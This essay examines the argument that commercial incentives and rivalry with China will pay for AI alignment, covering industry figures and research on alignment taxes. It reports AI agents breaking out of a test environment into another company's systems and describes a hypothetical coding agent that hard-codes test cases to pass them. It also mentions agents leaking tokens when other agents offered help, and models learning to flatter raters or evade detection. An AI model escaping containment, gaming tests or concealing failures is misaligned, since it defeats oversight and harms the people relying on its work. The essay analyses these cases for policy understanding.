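# The tech-right argument that markets and rivalry with China will pay for AI alignment

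## What the argument claims and who makes it

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. It takes money, computing power and skilled researchers, and people in AI policy disagree about who will supply them. One answer comes from the American technology right, or tech right, a group of writers, investors and officials who combine right-of-centre politics with support for rapid technological development and light regulation. Some of them argue that alignment makes AI systems more useful to customers and more trustworthy in war, so companies and governments will fund it for their own advantage without a law requiring them to. Opponents reply that companies racing one another will skimp on safety, and that companies have little reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers.

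In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that hundreds of its AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's AI czar, answered on 13 September with a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints at length. He told them to go ahead and slow down, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He argued that trading some raw power for reliability, which they could call "alignment" if they wanted, was simply good business because "the market already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorized ways."

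Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made much the same case within days. He wrote that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so AI companies have a "strong natural incentive" to align them, and any company that neglects alignment will fall behind. TechCentral.ie's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* also reports that Silicon Valley figures close to the White House endorsed his post.

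### Alignment, reliability and interpretability

In his aside about what to call it, Sacks treats alignment as another word for reliability. The two overlap, but much of the argument depends on how they differ. Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly in ordinary use, and a customer can largely observe it. Alignment concerns what the system pursues, which a customer often cannot observe.

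Suppose a retailer asks a coding agent to repair the program that calculates its delivery charges, and supplies forty sample orders with the correct charges as a test. The agent can't find the fault, so it writes a few lines that recognise those forty orders and return the expected charges. All forty tests pass, which makes the agent perfectly reliable by the retailer's only measure. But the retailer wanted a program that charges real customers correctly, and the agent did not pursue that. An agent that attempted a real repair, got thirty-eight orders right and reported the two failures would be better aligned, but less reliable on the test.

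The market may well correct this agent. If wrong charges turn up in the first week's orders, the retailer will complain or change supplier, which gives the developer a commercial reason to train the agent to stop making them. But customers complain only about the cheating they discover. Training against complaints could produce an honest agent or one that cheats only where customers seldom look, and the developer could not tell which from sales figures.

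Interpretability research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, could help here. A researcher would examine the numerical activity inside the model as it wrote the code, looking for signs that it represented the forty orders as a test to get round. If the method worked reliably, it would show whether the code was a repair or a cheat before anyone lost money. The retailer normally has no access to the model's internals, so it cannot check this itself and has to rely on the developer's word that somebody has.

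When tech-right writers say that customers want alignment, they usually mean the part customers can observe. Judd Rosenblatt, whose essay is the fullest statement of the argument, says that models which reliably do what developers and users want are better products. That is hard to dispute, but "alignment" also covers good conduct that buyers can't check, and whether they will pay for that is a separate question.

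### The writers and their interests

Rosenblatt runs AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research. In *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025) writes as a conservative addressing conservatives. He accepts Sacks's view that halting AI development is hopeless, and tries to persuade Washington policymakers wary of "safety" that alignment is a source of competitive advantage. He wants public money for neglected lines of alignment research, and his company pursues such lines, so he stands to gain if he succeeds. AE Studio has been open about this. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, a post from late 2024 about its meetings with Republican lawmakers, the company admits in a footnote that it was at first disinclined to lobby for the kind of work it does, but did so because people advised it to be more direct. This interest is a reason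 to look closely at the evidence Rosenblatt picks, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is the think tank most closely associated with this strand of thought. It began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, took its present name in 2023 and now has its headquarters beside the US Capitol. Its supporters include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as well as two philanthropic funders, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, that also pay for research on catastrophic risks from AI. Its money therefore comes from both sides of the debate. FAI generally takes no institutional positions and lets its staff disagree in public, so there is no single "FAI view" of who should fund alignment.

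Its best-known writer on AI, Dean Ball, spent five months in the White House as the main staff drafter of the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 programme for AI. Drayson's *Updates from the AI Team* reports that he moved to OpenAI in mid-2026 as Head of Strategic Futures and remains a non-resident senior fellow at FAI. Around the time the move was announced, he said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he would keep an independent public voice. His remarks on markets and catastrophic risk date from September 2025, before he joined OpenAI.

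Ball calls himself a "regulation sceptic and techno-optimist", but he has supported some AI regulation. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he says he opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the risks of the most advanced models, because he thought its liability provisions were premature and disliked its use of training compute to decide which models it covered. He says he then backed its successor, SB 53, partly because OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason step by step, had persuaded him that capabilities would improve quickly. He has also disagreed with the administration he served, telling The Cognitive Revolution that he would have resigned over the Defense Department's decision to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

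Samuel Hammond, FAI's director of AI policy and chief economist, is an important figure on the tech right, but there is no good reason to attribute this argument to him. The recent pieces by him that Drayson lists are about Chinese industrial policy, export controls and the influence of think tanks.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, also has a large influence on AI policy. *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), a Polish profile of him in Spider's Web, cites the *New York Times* as reporting that the firm and its two founders have given over $115 million in the current election cycle, more than any other disclosed donor. He sits on the president's science and technology council and on a Pentagon advisory body. The profile also relays a Bloomberg report that a former official credits the firm's chief lobbyist with an effective veto over proposals to regulate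 AI, which the White House denies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the greatest threat to technology start-ups. This is an argument against regulation, but it does not amount to a claim that markets will pay for alignment. AE Studio mentions thinkers like Andreessen only as people who might one day fund alignment work.

Sacks does make the claim. He chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation, are senior executives at Craft. Zuckerberg is an executive defending his own company's freedom to build, and he fits the definition of the tech right less closely than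 the others. His version of the argument matters because it is the most explicit about incentives.

### The premises

No single writer sets the whole argument out step by step. Assembled from what these people say, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Alignment work improves the product.
2. Buyers reward the improvement.
3. The company that pays for the work keeps enough of the gain to justify the cost.
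4. Competition does not push the work out in favour of speed.
5. Rivalry with China moves governments to pay as well.
6. So mandates are unnecessary.

The first premise is that there is no "alignment tax", the performance, money or time that a developer loses by making a system aligned. Rosenblatt thinks the tax is often negative, meaning that alignment work leaves the developer with a better system. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed RLHF to make models less toxic and dangerous, but he says companies adopted it chiefly because it made models better at tasks and at conversation. He lists ten more technical papers in support, and grants that not every alignment technique will bring a net benefit.

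The evidence for the second premise consists of statements by Sacks, Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. In a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, Wang says that people need agents they can trust to do what they ask, that Meta is rapidly increasing the share of its effort that goes into alignment, and that alignment could become the "gating factor" for building larger systems. These are claims by interested parties about their own customers and budgets. Still, some executives find it useful to present alignment as a selling point, which is at least weak evidence that they expect buyers to care about it.

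The third premise gets the least attention. A company might improve its product through alignment research and still regret the expense if rivals could copy the result for free. Rosenblatt comes close to this problem when he writes that the entire field benefits as more organisations contribute. He presents this as an attraction, and it is one for the public, but for a finance director deciding whether to pay for the research this year, it is closer to a reason to wait for another company to do it.

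Rosenblatt expects competition to favour aligned AI once trustworthy decisions become commercially valuable. Where alignment adds costs at first, he expects early investment to reduce them, just as decades of military research turned precision guidance from million-dollar prototypes into affordable components. In an earlier post, AE Studio says more frankly that many of its ideas look significantly more plausible if negative alignment taxes materialise. It thinks it "quite safe to bet" that a Republican government would not tolerate large positive ones. The fourth premise therefore depends on the first. If a piece of alignment work made models slower or weaker, Rosenblatt and AE Studio would themselves expect the pressure for more capable AI to prevail.

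The fifth premise brings in war and China. Rosenblatt's analogy is the F-16 fighter. A group of dissidents known as the Lightweight Fighter Mafia wanted a light, agile aircraft, and military leaders thought the idea naïve. The plane then outfought heavier ones and sold around the world, to air forces that had no interest in the group's theories and merely wanted to win. Alignment, on this analogy, looks like a handicap until somebody flies it. (The customers in the story were governments, a detail that suits an argument for public funding rather better than an argument for leaving things to the market.)

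*Making a conservative case for alignment* presents the strategic half of the argument, which is that if alignment research makes AI systems more useful, investing in it is investing in American technological leadership. The post also warns that an unaligned artificial general intelligence, one as capable as people across most intellectual work, would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would. Sacks brings up China for a different purpose, saying that Beijing is very unlikely to join a global agreement and that any talk of regulation has to take this into account. That gives Washington a reason to avoid restraining American companies, but no particular reason to spend money on alignment.

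Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The premises establish that somebody will pay for some alignment work. Showing that mandates are unnecessary also requires showing that the spending is enough and that companies will fund the work that prevents the worst outcomes. A developer could spend heavily on keeping its coding agent from annoying retailers and nothing on whether the agent behaves differently when it detects a test. Ball addresses this gap, but Zuckerberg and Sacks do not.

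### What would count as a mandate

A mandate here means a legal duty to do safety work. Governments can encourage that work in several other ways, and people who oppose mandates can disagree about all of them.

| Instrument | What the government does | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | Pays for alignment work through grants, tax credits or free computing time | The grants and compute credits that Rosenblatt proposes |
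| Purchasing condition | Favours suppliers that do the work when it buys AI | The preferential contracting that Rosenblatt proposes |
| Disclosure duty | Makes developers publish how they handle risk, and leaves the handling to them | The transparency provisions of California's SB 53 |
| Opt-in scheme | Gives a legal benefit to developers that choose oversight by licensed private bodies | Independent verification organisations, a model that Ball supports |
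| Mandate | Makes the safety work itself a legal duty | A compulsory safety approval, which Sacks rejects |

One of Rosenblatt's proposals is hard to classify in this scheme. He would require computing centres on federal land, or built with federal money, to set aside a percentage of their capacity for alignment research that is also good for capability. The requirement resembles a purchasing condition because a company could avoid it by building on private land with private money, but it would feel much like a mandate to a company that had already built on federal land.

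The table omits liability because liability makes a company pay after its product has done harm and does not prescribe work beforehand. A person can therefore oppose every mandate and still rely heavily on the law, which is roughly Sacks's position. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants product liability to discipline AI in place of an approval regime. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but complains that people on the "technolibertarian right" treat this as an argument against regulation. He gives the example of the investor Joe Lonsdale, in an interview that Sacks promoted. Marcus is right that support for liability is not by itself an argument against regulation, because someone would also have to show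 that the threat of lawsuits is strong enough to achieve what the rules it replaces would.

### Three versions of the argument

The strictest version holds that customers' preferences and competition will pay for all the alignment work that society needs. None of the writers and executives discussed here defends that in full. Zuckerberg comes nearest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, attributes to him the view that market forces and competition will push companies to make their models safe. But he also says that exposure to liability forces companies to act responsibly, and he wants a larger and more varied set of independent evaluators. Sacks, who told CBS News that the alarm over AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), also relies on the courts. Both men defend a market backed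 by the courts, so critics who attack a pure free-market position are attacking one that neither has so far taken.

Rosenblatt and AE Studio argue for a second version, which adds public money but still no mandates. In the heading of one proposal, Rosenblatt promises to encourage adoption "without penalizing nonadoption", and he looks to the kind of high-risk research that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded when others would not. AE Studio reports that lawmakers were receptive to a public-private effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. It asks for substantial federal spending on neglected approaches, with "lightweight governance" in place of restrictive regulation. Apart from the rule for federal land, the position is coherent. Rosenblatt also says that far too many alignment projects remain starved of resources, which is incompatible with the strictest version of the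 argument. If companies already captured the full commercial value of this research, they would be funding it, and he would not need to ask Washington for money.

The third and most modest version is that the market will pay for ordinary reliability but cannot be counted on to address catastrophic risk. Ball stated it in a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. According to the published summary, which paraphrases him, he thinks many of the measures that would help against catastrophic risks also make products more reliable and reduce present-day harms. In the summary's account, he gives the example of *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a suicide, in which the technical fixes are similar to those that would keep a model from helping to build a biological weapon. A company that builds such safeguards to protect ordinary users and reduce its legal risk would then have part of what it needs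 against catastrophic risks.

Ball accepts that the overlap has limits. In the same interview, he said one can "definitely" believe that markets, insurance and liability will not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes. He therefore supports transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, and he likes the idea of private supervisory bodies under government oversight. These positions set him apart from Sacks, though both men are sceptical of regulation and served the same president.

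Some people outside the right also believe that alignment helps the United States compete. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI could cause human extinction, attacked Sacks's policy on chip exports in May 2025. His post, *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (Zvi, 2025), argued that more work on alignment and security would "actively help us win the race against China", because it would let Americans put AI to wider and better use. He thinks it is wrong to rank winning that race above human survival, but he addresses the point to readers who do. He agrees with AE Studio on the first premise and on the strategic value in the fifth, but this does not support the conclusion. He was complaining that the government had failed to pursue an advantage he considered obvious, so on his account a strategic benefit can exist for some time without anyone in power paying for it.

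## Whether alignment work makes a better product

The argument's first premise is that the alignment tax is zero or negative. The LessWrong wiki entry *Alignment tax* describes two extremes. Under "No Tax", aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. Under "Max Tax", aligning a system eliminates all of its performance. Rosenblatt's negative tax would be better than "No Tax", because alignment would improve performance.

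*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, with the idea of an alignment tax and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing it. Experiments on the tax came later, and *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces them back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). In that paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that modest alignment measures did not compromise the performance of large models.

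Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's early work on training models with human feedback, separates three costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the money, computing and staff time that the work consumes. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one aligned enough to release. Leike suggests converting the performance tax into money by asking how much extra computing the aligned model needs to catch up. If it has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, because three of the four attempts are extra. (Leike's own figure is 40%, which counts the first attempt as well.)

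Any such measurement needs a baseline, and much of the disagreement about the tax comes from the choice of one. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on models that reason step by step, uses the simplest baseline, which is the same model before safety training. It defines the tax as a negative value of Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀), where J(θ₀) and J(θ) are the model's scores on reasoning tasks before and after that training. This works well when the original model is already a usable product, but badly for a raw language model, which has only learned to continue text, because almost any training in following instructions will make it more useful. A company interested only in sales would sell a model trained hard to be helpful, with no effort spent on making it harmless, so an aligned model has to match that product rather than the raw model.

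### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF is the argument's best example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, not to do what a user asks. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train it to follow instructions, and the work had three steps.

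1. Contractors wrote prompts and good answers to them, and also answered some prompts from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and contractors ranked between four and nine of them at a time. OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives every answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores until the difference r(A) − r(B) matches the log odds that a contractor would prefer A to B.
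3. The language model practised on about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers that score well. A penalty for straying too far from the model of step 1 discouraged it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

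According to Ouyang and colleagues' figures, the first and third steps took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Leike roughly guesses that the whole development, including staff and contractors, cost 5 to 20% as much as GPT-3's. The team concluded that, for its customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. A commenter on AE Studio's 2024 post *The case for a negative alignment tax* objected that alignment carries a hidden tax whenever the same money would have bought more capability elsewhere. The team's conclusion answers that objection for RLHF in 2022, since the money would not have bought more capability elsewhere.

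But InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on two standard tests of reading comprehension, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, and translation from French. OpenAI reduced these losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step. The resulting model beat GPT-3 at choosing endings but still trailed it on translation and both reading tests. Benchmark losses like these can have almost no effect on sales. Few customers had much reason to mind them, because classification and question answering made up about 18% of what they used the models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

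Anthropic soon reported an even better result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which applied RLHF to models of many sizes. Small models suffered what Bai and colleagues call severe alignment taxes, scoring lower on a wide range of tests. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, RLHF raised scores when the models answered without worked examples and did not lower them when examples were provided. The large models improved on every general test in the set except one of trivia, and RLHF also improved the programming of models that Anthropic had already trained on code. Bai and colleagues warn that experimenting only on small models could lead to the wrong conclusion. The warning is fair, and it also applies to any later study of small models that finds a large tax.

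But these results combine obedience and avoiding harm, which customers value differently. InstructGPT's trainers told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, even when a user asked for something harmful, and left the harder decisions for later. The finished model mostly did as it was told. It produced fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, about as many without that instruction, and far more when instructed to be toxic. InstructGPT was attractive largely because it was obedient, which is a part of alignment that buyers can see for themselves.

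Bai and colleagues collected separate judgments on helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that the two conflict. A reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at predicting the other. Larger reward models handled both better, and the resulting assistants were very helpful and much less harmful than assistants trained for helpfulness alone. These results are encouraging, but they don't show what the assistants lost through harmlessness training. Another reader of AE Studio's post argued that the model would probably have been more capable if raters had ignored harm and rewarded only helpfulness. AE Studio conceded that it may be too simple to call a whole technique a negative tax. It still thinks that a method invented for safety could prove so useful that even "greedy capitalists" would have to adopt it. RLHF is a good example of such a method, but a weaker example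 of companies paying for a model to refuse.

AE Studio also accepts that RLHF is far from perfect and will not scale to much more capable systems. Human raters can only penalise behaviour they recognise as bad, so a model may learn to avoid being caught or to flatter the raters. This may be tolerable in today's chatbots, but it means that the most successful commercial alignment technique trains models on what people notice.

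### AE Studio's ten papers

The rest of Rosenblatt's technical evidence is a list of ten papers from 2023 to 2025. He summarises what each one found and adds a note on its "alignment benefit". In several cases, only the note connects the paper with alignment.

Four of the ten are clearly about alignment. *Aligner* is a small add-on model that learns the difference between good and bad answers and corrects a larger model's answers, making them more helpful, harmless and honest. *Multi-Objective RLHF* produces a range of models that balance goals such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and outperforms other methods on those goals. *Feature Guided Activation Additions* steers a model by changing its internal activity as it runs.

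*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, by Lin and colleagues, is an odd choice for the list, since it documents the tax that Rosenblatt hopes to argue away. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax. Lin's paper showed that models lost some of their ability in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after RLHF. Averaging the model's weights from before and after the training was the best remedy. Rosenblatt calls the remaining loss minimal, and the survey likewise notes a slight drawback. That is good news for companies that want to align their models, though the models still lose some ability.

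Four other papers are about solving problems correctly. *Zero-Shot Verification-Guided Chain of Thought* has a model check its own steps in mathematics and common-sense questions. *Critique Fine-Tuning* trains models to criticise wrong solutions, instead of the usual method of copying right ones. With about 50,000 examples and an hour of training, it matched the mathematical results of models trained on vastly more data. *Step-KTO* marks each step of a mathematical argument right or wrong. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* has a model generate, combine and refine candidate plans, which greatly raises its success rate on complex planning tasks. Companies would pay for these results, but Rosenblatt has relabelled research on accuracy and reasoning as alignment. In his summaries, none of the four papers tests whether a model pursues what its users intend, particularly when nobody checks.

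The remaining two papers fall in between. *Shepherd* is a model that finds errors in other models' answers and suggests corrections, and human judges preferred its criticism to that of much larger models. *RAG-Reward* applies RLHF to systems that look up documents before answering, to make them more accurate and less likely to invent facts. Both papers apply alignment methods to a kind of reliability that customers can check, which is the part of alignment that least needs outside funding.

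Sorted this way, the list is weaker than it looks. The most impressive gains on hard tasks come from the papers on reasoning, while the papers on alignment report better conduct, more precise control or a smaller loss. Rosenblatt can partly defend the list because a technique invented for one purpose can serve the other. Checking each step of an argument, for example, improves the answer and leaves a record that a supervisor can inspect. But he says in a footnote that capabilities research yields alignment progress only by an "unreliable and indirect" path, and four of his ten examples seem to have taken that path.

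AE Studio considers it highly unlikely that methods like these would be enough for superintelligent systems, and accepts that more capable models could have more ways of getting round human oversight. A third reader of its 2024 post explained why this matters for the alignment tax. Alignment research could make AI more useful on average, making the average tax negative, while safe transformative AI remained harder to build than the dangerous kind. The tax would then still be positive in the case that decides whether people survive. AE Studio agreed and said this is why it looks for techniques that by their nature improve both alignment and capability.

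### When safety scores only measure capability

Rosenblatt sees the overlap between alignment and capability as good news, but *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study led by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, treats it as a reason for suspicion. The title refers to passing off improvements in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers started with the scores of several dozen language models on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and the researchers used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the single scale that captures most of this shared variation. For chat models, this scale accounted for about 71% of the differences in scores. Each model's position on the scale is its capabilities score. The researchers then ranked the models by that score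 and by their results on a safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| What the safety test looks for | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
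| Conversation that suits human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answers that users prefer in blind comparisons | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Confidence that matches actual accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
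| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

For comparison, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. By that standard, MT-Bench, which developers use to measure alignment, is another test of capability. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern, though somewhat weaker, in models without chat training, some of which scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models. Much of what the test rewards seems to come from larger models and better general training.

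Sacks and Zuckerberg could welcome the upper half of the table. If truthfulness and helpfulness improve as companies pursue capability, the market is already paying for them and no law is needed. Ren and colleagues agree with much of this. They advise safety researchers to leave problems that larger models will probably solve and work on those that persist as models grow.

Their critics rely on the lower half of the table, where greater capability left the problem unchanged or made it worse, so a company that wanted safer models had to do separate work. The high correlations in the top rows are a particular problem for Rosenblatt, because he wants public money for alignment research that also improves capability. Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one source of safetywashing, since researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work. A government that funded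 "alignment" as measured by the tests in the top rows could end up subsidising product development that companies would have done anyway.

These figures compare different models, so they don't directly measure an alignment tax, which is a change in one model after one kind of training. The table is compatible with a technique that makes a model more resistant to jailbreaks without making it worse in other ways. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since had time to work on flattery and jailbreaks, so the exact numbers are probably out of date. The distinction between problems that growth solves and problems that it doesn't is more durable than the result in any one row.

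### Reasoning models and agents

Models that reason at length before answering give researchers a better baseline because they are useful before safety training. In these models the tax is often large. *Safety Tax* (Huang et al., 2025) followed open models through two stages. Training in reasoning improved their reasoning but made them less safe, and safety training then made them safer but worse at reasoning. After training on a set of refusals called DirectRefusal, accuracy fell by 15.16 points on a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters and by 14.64 points on another model called LIMO. The researchers suspected that examples closer to the DeepSeek model's own way of reasoning would do less damage. Such examples did reduce the damage, but they also improved safety less, so the trade-off remained.

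The first of those stages is as much a problem for the argument as the second. Customers want models that reason well, but the training that improved the models' reasoning also weakened their safety. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites other work with the same finding, including an experiment in which training on step-by-step reasoning severely damaged a model's safety.

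The 15-point loss may overstate what a company would lose. Huang and colleagues added safety in a separate stage at the end, while a company with more money could mix it in throughout and choose its examples more carefully. Researchers have also found methods that reduce the loss. Some freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning while they train the rest, and others use shorter chains of reasoning in the safety examples. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards answers that a program can check. According to the 2025 survey on trustworthiness, earlier methods reduced the loss of general performance but didn't quite remove it. Rosenblatt's expectation that investment will lower the tax looks sound, but the number of people designing ways to avoid the tax suggests that it isn't usually negative.

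Agents pose a further difficulty because the behavior that makes them useful can also make them unsafe. AE Studio's *Media & writing* lists press coverage of an experiment from a hackathon the company ran, in which coding agents shared secret tokens and ran untrusted scripts after other agents offered to help with their work. An agent that refused all such offers would be safer, but slower whenever the help was real. A better-trained agent might learn to tell helpful offers from harmful ones, which would improve both safety and usefulness. Until then, developers have to decide how suspicious to make their agents, and every false alarm delays the customer.

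### Interpretability and modular training

Interpretability ought to have commercial uses. An engineer who can see why a model fails should be able to repair it faster, and a bank or hospital might pay more for a model whose decisions someone can explain. *Feature Guided Activation Additions* comes closest to such a use among the papers on Rosenblatt's list. It uses an interpretability tool to break a model's internal activity into recognisable features, then strengthens chosen features while the model runs. By his account, this gives more precise control than earlier ways of steering a model from inside. A company would also want to know whether it works better than the methods it already uses, which are writing clearer instructions and training the model a little more.

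Alignment researchers disagree about whether interpretability has yet contributed anything important to capability. Some doubt that it has, but expect it to as the tools improve. Others think it has influenced how engineers understand neural networks in general, a benefit that is hard to trace to any product and even harder to charge for. Companies may also have indirect reasons to fund the work, since it attracts recruits and teaches them skills they can later use elsewhere in the business. But these commercial motives give a company little reason to use interpretability for the purpose that matters most here, finding out whether a model is cheating where no customer will look.

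AE Studio's most interesting recent work is GRAM, a modular training method it developed with Anthropic. It aims to keep dangerous knowledge in separate modules of a model that the developer can switch on or off. Rosenblatt has discussed one way to do this, called gradient routing. Training normally adjusts parameters throughout a model after each batch of text. Gradient routing restricts the adjustments from dangerous material, such as text on making pathogens, to a chosen part of the model. If that works, switching off that part removes the dangerous knowledge and leaves the rest intact.

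The commercial appeal is considerable, because a developer could sell a single model with the biology module on for vetted laboratories and off for everyone else. It could also rely less on refusals, which frustrate honest users and can be circumvented by clever ones. In the correlations Ren and colleagues found, knowledge relevant to weapons rose steeply with capability, and GRAM is an attempt to break that connection. AE Studio lists a July 2026 piece in the *Wall Street Journal* which argues that alignment improves capability while isolating dangerous knowledge, and that winning the AI race and making AI safe are therefore the same problem.

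That overstates what the method does. Walling off knowledge could keep performance from falling elsewhere in the model, which is different from improving it. The company also reports in its list that Amodei named the work as a promising safety method in Anthropic's statement on open-weights models, which anyone can download and alter. His support is some evidence for the method, although he runs the company that helped develop it. Settling the matter would require comparing a modular model, with its dangerous module off, to an ordinary model that cost the same to train. The comparison would need to show how well each performs and how easily an outsider could restore the missing knowledge.

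### Which safety work pays for itself

The evidence supports the first premise for some safety work and contradicts it for the rest, and a single technique often includes both kinds. RLHF makes a model more useful when it trains the model to follow instructions and stop inventing facts, and less useful when it trains the model to refuse legitimate requests that look suspicious. There is therefore no single answer to whether "alignment" has a negative tax.

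Following instructions, correcting errors and sticking to the source all improve a model's performance, as the argument assumes, and companies adopted them voluntarily. Other alignment work neither helps nor hurts performance much. Averaging a model's weights from before and after RLHF keeps most of its alignment and most of its ability, and GRAM would also be neutral if it does what its developers hope. A company has no reason to object to neutral work, but it has to pay engineers to do it and earns nothing from customers for it, so a modest grant could change its decision. This is the best case for Rosenblatt's subsidies, and a better one than he makes, since he emphasises techniques that are already profitable.

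Other measures delay the product or make it less useful. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious safeguards, which interfered with some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards and attracted more users. He notes that the products differed in other ways, so the safeguards may not be the cause. But he thinks even a 10% loss of performance from alignment could be prohibitive where customers can easily switch to a competitor.

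OpenAI took about nine months to turn GPT-3 into an aligned product, and Leike says it later had enough tools and data to do a fairly good job in three. He does not expect alignment to stay that quick, because at some point more capable models will need new methods, including help from AI in judging work that people find hard to evaluate. Each extra month of testing or alignment work delays revenue from customers who would have paid for the unaligned version, even if the company has no competitors.

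The most expensive measure is to withhold a model altogether. For customers, this is the wiki's "Max Tax", since a model nobody can use has no performance. A company might still do it to avoid lawsuits or a scandal, but it would be paying to prevent a loss, and how much it pays will depend on how much of that loss it would bear itself.

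## What customers reward and what AI firms have funded

Making a model better brings in extra revenue only if buyers can tell it is better. If they can't, careful and careless developers can charge the same price, but the careful ones have higher costs. This is the main theoretical difficulty for the argument's second premise, that buyers reward alignment. George Akerlof described the problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), an economics paper about used cars.

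### The economics of hidden quality

In Akerlof's model, sellers know how good their cars are, but buyers don't. Quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality q is worth q thousand dollars to its owner and 1.5q thousand to a buyer, so selling any car could benefit both sides. Because buyers can't see q, every car has to sell at the same price, p thousand dollars. Owners whose cars are worth more than that keep them. The cars that remain on sale have an average quality of p/2, so a buyer values the average one at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, thousand dollars, which is less than the price. Cutting the price doesn't help, because it drives the best of the remaining cars off the market, and in the end nobody buys anything.

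Unlike Akerlof's car sellers, an AI developer chooses how good to make its product, but much the same problem arises. Suppose a business would pay an extra $12 a month for a coding agent that never conceals a failed task, and the necessary training would cost the developer $4 a month per customer. Both could gain from the training. But if the business can't distinguish this agent from one that conceals its failures well, it will pay the same for either, and the developer saves $4 by skipping the training. The market can therefore underpay for alignment even when the paying customer is the only one harmed.

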